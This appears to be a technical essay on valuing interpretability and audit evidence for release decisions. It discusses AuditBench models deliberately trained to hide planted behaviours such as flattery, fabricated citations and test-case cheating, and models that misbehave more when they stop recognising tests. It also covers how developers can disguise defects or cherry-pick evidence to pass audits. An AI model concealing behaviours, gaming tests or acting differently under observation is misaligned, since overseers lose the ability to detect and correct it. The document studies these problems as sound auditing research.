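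### Two ways to describe a model

The description consists of the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's scores on a few facts about the applicants, such as past defaults. The regulator first decides which facts the description will cover and what the coefficients must be. The lender can then build any model whose description has those coefficients. Each party has an ideal score for every applicant, and its loss is the average squared difference between the actual scores and its ideal ones.

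The lender's best response is to match the required coefficients and otherwise keep its ideal model. If the regulator chooses the coefficients well, the regulator's loss is

loss = min over b of E[(L(x) − R(x) − b · x_S)²]

where L(x) and R(x) are the lender's and the regulator's ideal scores for applicant x, x_S is the list of facts in the description, and b has one weight for each fact. The loss is the part of the disagreement that those facts can't account for.

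Blattner and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the facts. The agnostic explainer in effect chooses a description by its fidelity. It uses the facts that preserve the most information about the model's average behaviour, so it minimises the average of (L(x) − b · x_S)². The targeted explainer uses the facts that best account for the disagreement, L(x) − R(x), which minimises the regulator's loss for a description of that length.

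### One disputed number

An example adapted from Blattner and colleagues' 2021 draft shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose half of all applicants have defaulted before and 30% use most of their available credit, independently of past default. A score is a probability of repayment in percentage points. The regulator wants scores to be 30 points lower after a past default and 20 points lower for heavy credit use. The lender agrees about past defaults, but it earns high fees from heavy users and wants to lower their scores by only 10 points. Both agree about the average score, and the description can contain only one effect.

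In the lender's ideal model, past defaults account for 91% of the variance in scores (30² × 0.25 = 225, out of 246). The agnostic explainer therefore gives the effect of a past default. The regulator requires 30 points, which the lender was going to use anyway, so the regulator's loss is 10² × 0.21 = 21, the same as with no audit.

The targeted explainer gives the effect of heavy credit use, which accounts for only 9% of the variance. The regulator requires 20 points, and the lender complies. The lender has no other reason to depart from the regulator's ideal, so the loss falls to zero.

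The regulator could instead require a model simple enough to describe completely, such as one that uses only past defaults. That would eliminate the conflict, but the model would ignore credit use, and the regulator's loss would be 20² × 0.21 = 84, four times the loss without regulation. Blattner and colleagues prove that requiring a simple model is better for the regulator only when the regulator's ideal model is easier to summarise than the disagreement. They also find that neither remedy is needed if the parties care about different groups of applicants but agree on the right score for each person, because a flexible model can then suit both.

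A single number is not enough if the conflict has two dimensions. Suppose the lender wants to be lenient towards heavy users by 15 points if they have defaulted before and by 5 points if they have not. Without an audit, the regulator's loss is 26.25. If the regulator requires an average effect of 20 points for heavy use, the lender will mark down heavy users who have defaulted by 15 points and those who have not by 25. This meets the requirement, but a fifth of the loss remains. Adding a second number to the description, for the difference between the groups, would remove the rest.

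Blattner and colleagues show that a targeted description with k numbers can give the regulator the ideal outcome if the disagreement has at most k dimensions. With more dimensions, the regulator should cover the largest disagreements and accept the others. These dimensions are counted across every conflict the regulator might face. If ten lenders each want to distort a different coefficient, and the regulator can't tell which lender wants what, one number is not enough, even though each lender's conflict has only one dimension.

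### The credit study

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on American credit records. They trained boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) on more than 500 features of over 200,000 borrowers, to predict who would repay a new credit card. The regulator's aim was a smaller difference in average scores between minority applicants and others. Each description covered five variables, and the simulated lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The results on borrowers held out from training were as follows, with the reported errors converted to variance explained:

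| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Variance in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no regulation | 4.5 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 15% |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 12% |

Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that a very simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point, but their detailed results show that a gap of 1.0 point remains when the regulator chooses the simple model. The simple model therefore did narrow the gap, and its main drawback was worse prediction.

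The targeted explainer's advantage is clearest in approvals, but the regulator's objective in the study concerned scores, where most of the improvement came from using an explainer at all, whichever kind. The published figures imply that the regulator gave the score gap a weight of about 0.3 relative to squared error. At that weight, the agnostic explainer recovers about 57% of what the regulator loses by leaving the lender alone instead of dictating the whole model, and the targeted explainer recovers about 66%.

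The two explainers shared two of their five variables. The agnostic explainer otherwise relied on signs of past trouble, such as the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been delinquent. The targeted explainer used variables related to access to credit, such as the average credit card limit, which are more informative about group differences.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about predictions in a recession, and the choice of explainer hardly mattered. The average squared error in a recession was 0.178 without regulation, 0.156 with either explainer, and 0.151 with the regulator's ideal model. A history of missed payments helped predict both ordinary defaults and defaults in a recession, so a description of the model's average behaviour already captured most of the conflict between the developer and the regulator.

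No real lender took part in either test. The researchers calculated the lender's response from their theory, so the study shows how much a targeted description could achieve if lenders respond as the theory predicts. It can't show whether actual lenders would find other ways to pass.

### When the developer prepares for the method

The lender's response helps the regulator here because the description measures the disputed effect itself, so the lender can pass only by changing that effect. Many explanation methods instead detect a sign that usually accompanies a defect, and a developer may be able to remove the sign and keep the defect. In Blattner and colleagues' 2021 draft, a lender does this when the audit covers the wrong quantity. Suppose the lender adds 10 points to the scores of heavy credit users, who are 30% of applicants. This raises the average score by 3 points, which an audit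 of the average would detect. The lender can then lower everyone's score by 3 points, pass the audit, and still favour heavy users by 10 points.

Blackwell's theorem compares methods whose error rates are fixed for each state, and it holds the prior fixed too. If developers know the method in advance, both the error rates and the prior can depend on which method the auditor chooses, so the theorem does not apply.

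A ranking can reverse, as it can for methods A and D. Method A gives false alarms on 10% of sound models, and D on 40%. The prior is again 10% and the cost ratio 10. On models that nobody has prepared for an audit, A dominates D.

Now suppose that developers know when their models are defective, gain 1 unit from releasing one, and can spend 0.2 on disguising it. A disguise aimed at A reduces A's detection rate from 80% to 30%, and one aimed at D reduces D's from 85% to 75%. Disguising a model from A raises its chance of release from 20% to 70%, which is worth the cost. Disguising it from D raises the chance only from 15% to 25%, which is not. Developers will therefore disguise their defective models if the auditor announces A, but not if the auditor announces D:

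| | Method A | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, unprepared models | 80% | 85% |
| Value, unprepared models | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Detection rate after developers respond | 30% | 85% |
| Value after developers respond | 0.11 | 0.39 |

In this problem, A's value is its detection rate minus 0.19, so D becomes the better choice once A detects fewer than 58% of defective models. If A's detection rate fell below 19%, an auditor who still released the models A cleared would do worse than one who held every model.

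The auditor can no longer imitate D by adding noise to A's results. On disguised models, the procedure that used to reproduce D's results gives a detection rate of only 53%, still with 40% false alarms. Dominance is more robust when one method's output contains the other's for every possible model, disguised or not, as when a list of five SAE features includes all three from a shorter list. An auditor with the longer list can then do at least as well as one with the shorter list, but only if developers believe a promise to ignore the last two features, since they will otherwise prepare for all five.

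An auditor can do better by keeping developers uncertain than by announcing either method. If the auditor chooses at random, using A with a probability below 40% and D otherwise, a disguise aimed at A gains less than 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average, which is too little to make the disguise worthwhile. The auditor's average value can then be almost 0.48. But the auditor must follow the random draw, which may be difficult because A is the better method for every undisguised model.

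The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes giving regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes from giving information to the people the system evaluates. An audit evaluates the developer, so publishing every detail of the method helps a dishonest developer prepare. But it also helps an honest developer find and fix defects, and lets outsiders check the auditor's work.

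Some developers may respond to an audit by repairing their models, in which case the usual calculation understates the method's value. Suppose using A leads developers to fix half of all defects, so that only 5% of models are defective, and A works as well as before on the rest. The expected loss is 0.195. Without a signal, the auditor's lowest expected loss at the new prior is 0.5, so A seems to be worth 0.305. But if the auditor stopped using A, the defects would return and the loss would be 0.9, so the actual benefit of using A is 0.705.

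### When the developer supplies the evidence

In all of these cases the auditor chooses the method. Blattner and colleagues describe their setting as monitoring and contrast it with persuasion, the subject of *Bayesian Persuasion* by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011). In that theory, the party who wants a favourable decision designs the test and commits to reporting the result truthfully. The decision-maker knows how the test works, updates by Bayes's rule and takes whatever action is best for them. The party who designs the test can still gain a great deal by designing the right one.

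Suppose an auditor expects 10% of models to be defective, and counts holding a sound model as a loss of 1 and releasing a defective one as a loss of 10. Without evidence, the auditor holds every model. A developer then offers a test that never flags a sound model and flags 10% of defective ones. Out of 1,000 models, 990 pass, and 90 of those are defective. A model that passes therefore has a 1/11 chance of being defective, which leaves the auditor indifferent between releasing and holding it. If the auditor releases the models that pass, 99% of models reach the public, but the test is worth nothing to the auditor because the expected loss per model is still 0.9.

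At a cost ratio of 50, the developer has to offer a better test, which flags 82% of defective models and still flags no sound ones. Both error rates are lower than A's, but this test is also worth nothing to the auditor because the developer has made it only just convincing enough.

The auditor can do better by committing to a stricter standard. Suppose the cost ratio is 10, but the auditor announces they will release a model only if the probability of a defect is at most 1/51. A developer who believes this will supply the test that catches 82% of defective models, and the auditor's loss falls to 0.18. The test is now worth 0.72, more than A. But the announcement is hard to make credible, because an auditor who receives the weaker test loses nothing by releasing the models that pass.

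A developer that need not report every result can simply choose which ones to show. Suppose it runs three methods with A's error rates and unrelated mistakes, and shows the auditor one all-clear if it gets any. A defective model gets at least one all-clear 49% of the time, so the probability of a defect given the all-clear shown is 5.1%, compared with 2.4% if the developer had not selected it. At a cost ratio of 30, an auditor who knows about the selection should hold every model. An auditor who doesn't know will release the models with an all-clear, for an average loss of 1.46 instead of 0.9. If the developer had to show all three results, they would together be worth 0.63. Requiring developers to disclose every test they run could therefore matter more than improving the tests.

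### What frontier AI audits may lack

The targeted explainer depends on knowing where the parties' aims diverge. In the credit study, the regulator knew that the concern was race and had an estimate of each borrower's group, so finding the right variables was an ordinary prediction problem. An auditor of a frontier model may have no similar target to predict, especially when looking for the unknown misalignment that Anthropic's risk report discusses.

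Blattner and colleagues note that their result extends to a regulator who has only a probability distribution over the possible circumstances. The best description then minimises the expected remaining disagreement. An auditor could use this to divide effort between, say, looking for hidden sabotage and looking for flattery of users. But a conflict missing from the auditor's list gets no weight, however serious it is, whereas a broader method might still reveal it.

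The developer may not know where the conflict lies either. A lender chooses how to depart from the regulator's ideal, but a language model may acquire aims in training that its developer would reject too. Blattner and colleagues suggest that a designer worried about bias can treat the algorithm itself as the agent. However, the designer still has to specify the possible bias, and a trained model doesn't adjust its own coefficients to meet the auditor's requirements. If the developer trains the model until it passes the audit, the training may remove the defect or only the evidence of it.

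The model also assumes that descriptions are exact and that the regulator knows the distribution of applicants. Both assumptions can fail for language models. A prose description of an activation may contain invented claims, unlike a regression coefficient, which is correct by construction, and people may use a language model in ways that no test set covers. Because the payoff is an average squared error, even a targeted explainer could give too little weight to a defect that is rarely triggered.

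Blattner and colleagues assume in the 2021 draft that the penalty for failing an audit is infinite, so every lender passes. With finite penalties, some developers might accept the risk of failing. A regulator could add fines for harm after release, which it could impose without knowing where the developer's aims diverge from its own. But Blattner and colleagues also point out that a bad outcome may be due to bad luck rather than a bad model, and that heavy penalties for outcomes can make even well-intentioned lenders too cautious. Fines also come too late to prevent the harm, which is a serious limitation if one release could cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

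## What auditing experiments show about decision value

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and have auditors who have not been told about it investigate the model. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can measure a tool's uplift, which is how much better the same auditors do with the tool than without it. Uplift depends on what the auditors conclude, so it is much closer to the value of information than a fidelity score is.

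The auditing game in its current form began with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. Their model exploited flaws in its reward system and concealed this. Three of four human teams discovered the behavior (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human teams are scarce, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents, which can repeat an audit any number of times. Results from one flawed model may not apply to others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models.

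### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models by training four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, for each of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two versions learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe it, and two learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it. Many of the models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In the milder form of this training, the models imitated answers that another model had edited to remove the confession. In the stronger form, they also learned to avoid the original confessions.

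The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten possible behaviours and succeeded if one of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target in each configuration, or 896 times per configuration.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them on the target. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with the tool that had the target continue raw text without chat formatting, 53.2% with the one that had it write the user's messages, and 51.6% with the one that supplied the first words of its answers. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these techniques, it did no better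 than with chat alone.

There were five white-box tools. One listed active SAE features. Another was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The logit lens showed which tokens the model would predict if a middle layer were its last. The other two steered the model's activations, either towards honesty or towards the state it is in when it confesses. On average, these tools helped with only one of the four groups of models:

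| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Conversations | Milder | Within 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The gain in the first group is probably real for those 14 models, since the standard error from random variation between runs is at most about 3.6 points. But the researchers had adjusted the tools' settings on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training, so the results may favour models trained that way. The clearest success for SAEs also came from one of these 12, a model that argues against AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with SAE features, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

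The black-box tools also had limits. Raw text completion found more than 80% of behaviours in models trained on documents, perhaps because it resembles their training. But on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

### From success rates to payoffs

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the results give no false-alarm rate, and a success rate alone is not enough to calculate the value of information. Suppose an auditor faces the release decision with a 10% prior and a cost ratio of 10, and treats success rates as detection rates. Going from 35.5% to 58.0% would save the equivalent of 0.225 false alarms per model if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. A rise of 25 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would cancel that saving.

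Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and agents given this steering as a tool succeeded only 22.3% of the time. Such false leads only waste the agent's time in a benchmark where every model is flawed, but in a release decision they could also keep a sound model off the market.

The test would have to include sound models, and it is hard to be sure that a model is sound. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in their training data had taught many of the more strongly trained models to write the user's next message after finishing their own answer. They retrained the models and repeated every experiment. An agent that reports a real flaw like this one, which nobody planted, still fails the game.

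### Evidence that the agent did not use

Running a full audit for every design choice would have been too expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools in isolation. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and made ten guesses without talking to the target. In another, a judge given the right answer decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in isolation often failed to help the agent, and the researchers suggest three reasons.

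Agents often failed to use a tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, they never tried it. When they could choose the first words of the target's answer, they often chose words it would probably have written anyway. The versions with a second model avoided this problem because that model wrote the prompts for the agent. The second model was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater intelligence can't explain the improvement. Some of it may come from extra work outside the agent's 25,000-token limit, which did not include tool outputs.

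Noisy tools also distracted agents from approaches that would have worked. One tool supplied summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with only chat almost never considered.

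Agents did not always reach the right hypothesis from relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the Petri summaries plainly described a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, but agents mistook this for flattery. Such clues will be much more helpful to a judge who already knows the answer than to an auditor who has to think of it.

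### Whether any tool dominates

On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, 9 of the 12 tools led to worse results than chat alone. An ideal auditor would never do worse with an added tool, because it could ignore the tool. The losses must therefore come from how the agent used its tools and its limited budget, or from chance, and they don't show that the tools' outputs lack information. This means AuditBench ranks combinations of a tool and a particular agent.

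These rankings depend on the behaviour being audited as well as on the training. Agents with the Petri summaries recognised a model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, agents with the summaries succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. An auditor would therefore choose the summaries to check for deference, but might not choose them to check for hidden values.

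This suggests that neither combination dominates the other, but success rates alone can't prove it. Suppose agents with Petri often answered "self-preservation" when the real behaviour was protecting animals, and rarely otherwise. A reader who knew this could correct the mistake, and the summaries might then be better for both behaviours. To rule this out, researchers would need to publish how often each configuration leads to each answer, right or wrong, for each behaviour and for sound models. They could then use linear programming to check whether one configuration's answers are a garbling of another's. The same garbling would have to work for all four kinds of training, since an auditor of a real model doesn't know which kind it most resembles.

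They would also need more runs. With 16 runs, the estimate of a true 50% success rate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so an exact test would often find no recipe because of noise alone. With 400 runs, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to see in a model's activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied behaviours that arose naturally, mostly in real conversations. Their method, CHIVE, looks for something unexpected in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script in which randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses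 had the mistake.

Each experiment of this kind provides a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and gave a probability that the claim was true. The predictor could also call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times.

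None of the tools helped. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result but still found no uplift. They varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens the predictor could inspect, restored the claims their quality filters had removed, and repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

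The tools changed the predictors' answers but introduced about as many mistakes as they corrected. With the autoencoder, Opus 4.8 more often concluded that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. Someone especially concerned about false alarms might accept this trade, but could probably get a similar one without the tool by requiring a higher predicted probability before concluding that an edit has an effect. Equal AUCs don't rule out every benefit, because two ROC curves can cross and still have the same area beneath them. A tool could therefore help at some relative weightings of false alarms and misses, but finding out would require comparing the whole curves.

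The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to the prediction from the conversation improved the AUC by just 0.001.

This may explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. Narrow training often leaves traces of the planted behaviour in activations even when the prompt is unrelated, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. In CHIVE, the cause is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor has already read. It would help the predictor to know how the model reacts to it, but the tools rarely provided that information. Lindsey considers which contextual factors drove a model's decisions a natural question for interpretability, so this result is discouraging for at least some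 of the investigations Anthropic has in mind.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictors only to read the model's internals. The predictors could not edit the prompt, because that would amount to running the experiment. They also could not steer the model or otherwise change its activations, which can come close to doing the same. Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so nobody needs a tool for the task itself. The task is a proxy for questions that can't be tested this way, and a tool that fails at it could still help with those questions.

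Nobody knows how well an ideal predictor that didn't run the experiments could do, but there was probably some room for improvement. After Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of similar claims about its own behaviour, its AUC on the unfiltered claims was 0.033 higher than that of Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversations.

Some researchers think interpretability tools are better at suggesting explanations than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four cases in which natural-language autoencoders had revealed a cause, including the one where Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case, the right cause was among the first three in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The tool may still have saved time by indicating which guess to check. The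 comparison also applies only once someone has noticed a behaviour to describe, whereas the agents in AuditBench had to find the behaviour first.

### Comparing neurons before and after training

Another way to look for planted behaviours is to compare a model with the version it was trained from. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, do this with individual neurons, the model's own units, which avoids training an SAE or a probe. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, in proportion to how active it is. Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron from the passages that activate it most and what it contributes to the output. For detecting harmful text, neurons chosen this way were generally better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

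They applied the method to models with planted backdoors, which misbehave only after a trigger, models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The method is designed to find what training changed, so it suits narrow training especially well, and its success may not carry over to natural behaviours like those in CHIVE. An outside auditor would also need access to the earlier version of the model.

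Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Low scores on a test of the knowledge would not distinguish the two cases. The difference could matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since other people might recover hidden knowledge.

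### An estimate that changed before a release

Release decisions usually lack the known answer that auditing games have. Neel Nanda gives an example from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. When researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%. The increase would have given anyone who trusted the original zero good reason to revise their estimate of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

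A developer who would hold back any model with a misbehaviour rate above 5% would act differently at 0% and 8%, while one with a threshold of 20% would not. The 8% comes from an altered model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it does not predict the rate in ordinary use, which may be much lower.

Anthropic released the model even after this finding. The experiment could still have been valuable, because the value of information depends on everything the experiment might have found. A rise to 80% might well have led to a different decision. The result could also have affected other choices, such as how closely to monitor the model or how to design the next tests.

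This kind of experiment requires changing the model's activations, which CHIVE's rules forbid, so CHIVE's lack of uplift is only weak evidence against it. Karvonen and colleagues themselves give a model's unspoken awareness of a test as an example of a cause that no clean edit to the prompt can isolate. They observe that Anthropic used interpretability on several such questions in its system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, mostly with caveats about how far to trust the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and supported their findings with independent methods. Agreement between methods is reassuring when nobody can check the answer, provided the methods don't share weaknesses.

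### Stronger and weaker auditors

All the AuditBench results come from using one small model as the auditor. A stronger agent might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful packaging of tools may matter less as agents improve. But a stronger agent might also need the tools less. For example, if it found 95% of planted behaviours by chatting alone, the tools could add at most 5 percentage points.

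The evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents benefit from interpretability tools. Agents based on the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited from natural-language autoencoders when auditing Claude Haiku 3.5, though their target and tools differed from those in AuditBench. In CHIVE, however, three of the strongest models of the time gained nothing, and one of them did much worse with two of the tools.

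In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues varied the reader's ability. They trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave these explanations to five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone, so an explanation could raise their accuracy less and lower it more.

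A developer therefore can't assume that uplift measured with Haiku 4.5 will apply to its own auditors, whether they are people or more capable agents. AuditBench's models, agent and test framework are public, so researchers can repeat the audits with agents of different ability. If they give every agent the same budget and count the tools' outputs against it, they can learn which tools still justify their share of the budget as auditors improve.

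## What a claim of decision-relative sufficiency requires in practice

A developer that has measured a tool's uplift may want to claim more than that the tool helped. It may want to tell a customer or a regulator that its auditor has enough evidence for a particular release. This means that better evidence would raise the expected payoff by no more than a stated amount. To support the claim, the developer has to:

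1. Name the possible actions and the person who chooses between them.
2. Define the state so that someone can check whether it holds.
3. State a prior and a range of cost ratios.
4. Fix the baseline evidence, which is what the auditor would have without any of the candidate methods.
5. Estimate how much each candidate method adds to the baseline.
6. Compare the result with the best that any evidence could achieve.
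7. Subtract the cost of each method.

Guo and colleagues think researchers can turn any use of an explanation into a decision problem, as long as there is a true state that the decision-maker is uncertain about. In their formal version of the auditing game, the auditor's action is to name the bias in a model's training data, and a correct answer scores 1. That is enough for a benchmark, but it doesn't specify what anyone would do with the answer. A claim about a release has to begin by defining the release decision.

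### One audit, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a new coding model to maintain a bank's payment software. The head of deployment will release the model to the bank or hold it back, following an auditor's verdict. The auditor is an AI agent working with two security engineers.

The developer is worried that the model might sabotage the software. That is too vague to check, so the developer calls a model defective if it adds an unrequested login on at least one in 1,000 tasks from a fixed collection of banking tasks. This definition covers only what engineers can find by reading code, not the model's aims. To show with 95% confidence that a model is below the limit, engineers would need to review about 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no unrequested logins, which is why the developer wants a faster method.

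Four of the developer's last 40 trial models had the defect, so the developer sets the prior at a rough 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 24%. It sets the loss from holding back a sound model at 1 and believes the loss from releasing a defective one would be between 5 and 30.

The baseline is the set of black-box tests the auditor already runs. The developer should choose the best black-box tests the budget allows, because a weak baseline makes every other method look good. The developer should also give the auditor the same total budget in every condition.

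There are two candidate methods, a probe and a tool that describes activations in prose. The developer tries them on 60 models it knows to be defective and 100 it knows to be sound:

| Auditor's evidence | Defective models flagged | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | 42 of 60 | 10 of 100 |
| Black-box tests and descriptions | 54 of 60 | 3 of 100 |
| Black-box tests and probe | 60 of 60 | 10 of 100 |

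At a cost ratio of 10, an auditor with only the black-box tests has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.39. With the probe as well, the expected loss is 0.09, so the probe adds 0.30. The gains across the range are:

| Cost ratio | Smallest loss with black-box tests alone | Gain from descriptions | Gain from probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
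| 30 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

In the last row, following the black-box tests would lose 0.99, so an auditor with no other evidence should hold every model. The second column also gives the value of perfect information at each ratio.

The probe is the better choice at all three ratios if it costs 0.02 per model and the descriptions cost 0.10, although the descriptions were slightly ahead at a ratio of 5 before costs. The gain determines whether the probe is worth buying, but the sufficiency of the evidence depends on the remaining loss, which is 0.09 when the auditor has both the probe and the black-box tests. If the black-box tests alone had left a loss that small, the developer could have made the same claim without a probe.

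### Estimating what an ideal reader could achieve

Perfect information may be too demanding a comparison because the auditor's reports may not contain enough information to identify every defect, even for an ideal reader. To find out what such a reader could achieve, researchers could group identical reports and count how many in each group came from defective models. But no two pages of prose are identical, so each report would form its own group with one known answer. A reader who had learned from these groups would score 100% on them, even if the reports consisted of random letters.

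Guo and colleagues avoid this kind of overfitting by coarsening the evidence, which means merging similar pieces of it:

1. Divide the cases at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Sort the explanations into clusters, trying various numbers of clusters.
3. Within each cluster, separate the cases by the model's output, then sort the inputs into smaller clusters.
4. In each small cluster, estimate the probability of each state from the training half and choose the best action for those probabilities.
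5. Score these actions on both halves, and reject the grouping if the training score is higher by more than a small tolerance.
6. Keep the grouping with the highest score on all the data.

The tolerance was 0.01 in most of their analyses and 0.005 in the audit for toxic training data, where the score was accuracy.

If half the reports came from defective models, grouping the random letters with one training report per cluster would give 100% accuracy on the training half and about 50% on the test half, so the fifth step would reject the grouping. With ten training reports per cluster, the more common state would make up about 62% of a cluster by chance, and test accuracy would still be about 50%. The average gap between training and test accuracy would fall below one percentage point only with about 1,600 training reports in each cluster. Clusters of informative reports can be much smaller,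 because a type of report that comes from a defective model 90% of the time will rarely look reassuring by chance.

The final score is still somewhat optimistic because it includes the training half and because the test half helped to select the grouping. A third set of cases, unused until the end, would give a fairer estimate.

For a claim of sufficiency, underestimating the ceiling is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes the auditor seem closer to the best attainable result than they are. Merging reports can cause this error, since it discards detail that an ideal reader of the full reports might use to score higher. With only 160 test models, the developer in the example can't estimate this ceiling well and should keep perfect information as the comparison.

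Guo and colleagues add two precautions for studies with people. Participants should see the coarsened evidence, because otherwise they may have details that the ideal reader lacks and could beat the supposed ceiling. Researchers should also check whether the ideal reader performs better when given people's unaided decisions as extra evidence. If it does, the people know something that isn't in the data, and the ceiling has to include it.

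### Decision curves

For two decades, medical researchers have compared diagnostic tests across a range of assumptions about how harmful a missed diagnosis is relative to a false alarm. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Measures of accuracy ignored the consequences of mistakes, while a full decision analysis often required information that researchers didn't have. Decision curve analysis needs only the data used to test the prediction model and a range of probabilities of disease at which a patient might choose treatment.

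Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's switching belief is 10%, and missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The quantity on the curve is

net benefit = detection rate × π − false-alarm rate × (1 − π) × w

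where π is the share of people with the disease and w is the odds at the switching belief, here 1/9. In an audit, holding a model takes the place of the biopsy, and w is 1 divided by the cost ratio. Releasing every model has a net benefit of zero. The other options in the example have these net benefits:

| Cost ratio | Switching belief | Hold every model | Black-box tests | With descriptions | With probe |
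|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | −0.080 | 0.052 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Net benefit is measured in correct detections. At a cost ratio of 10, the probe's advantage over the black-box tests is 0.03, which is equivalent to catching three more defective models in every hundred with no extra false alarms. Multiplying this advantage by the cost ratio gives 0.30, the gain calculated earlier. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* proves that, in general, net benefit is expected loss on a different scale, so the same method is best on both measures at any given cost ratio.

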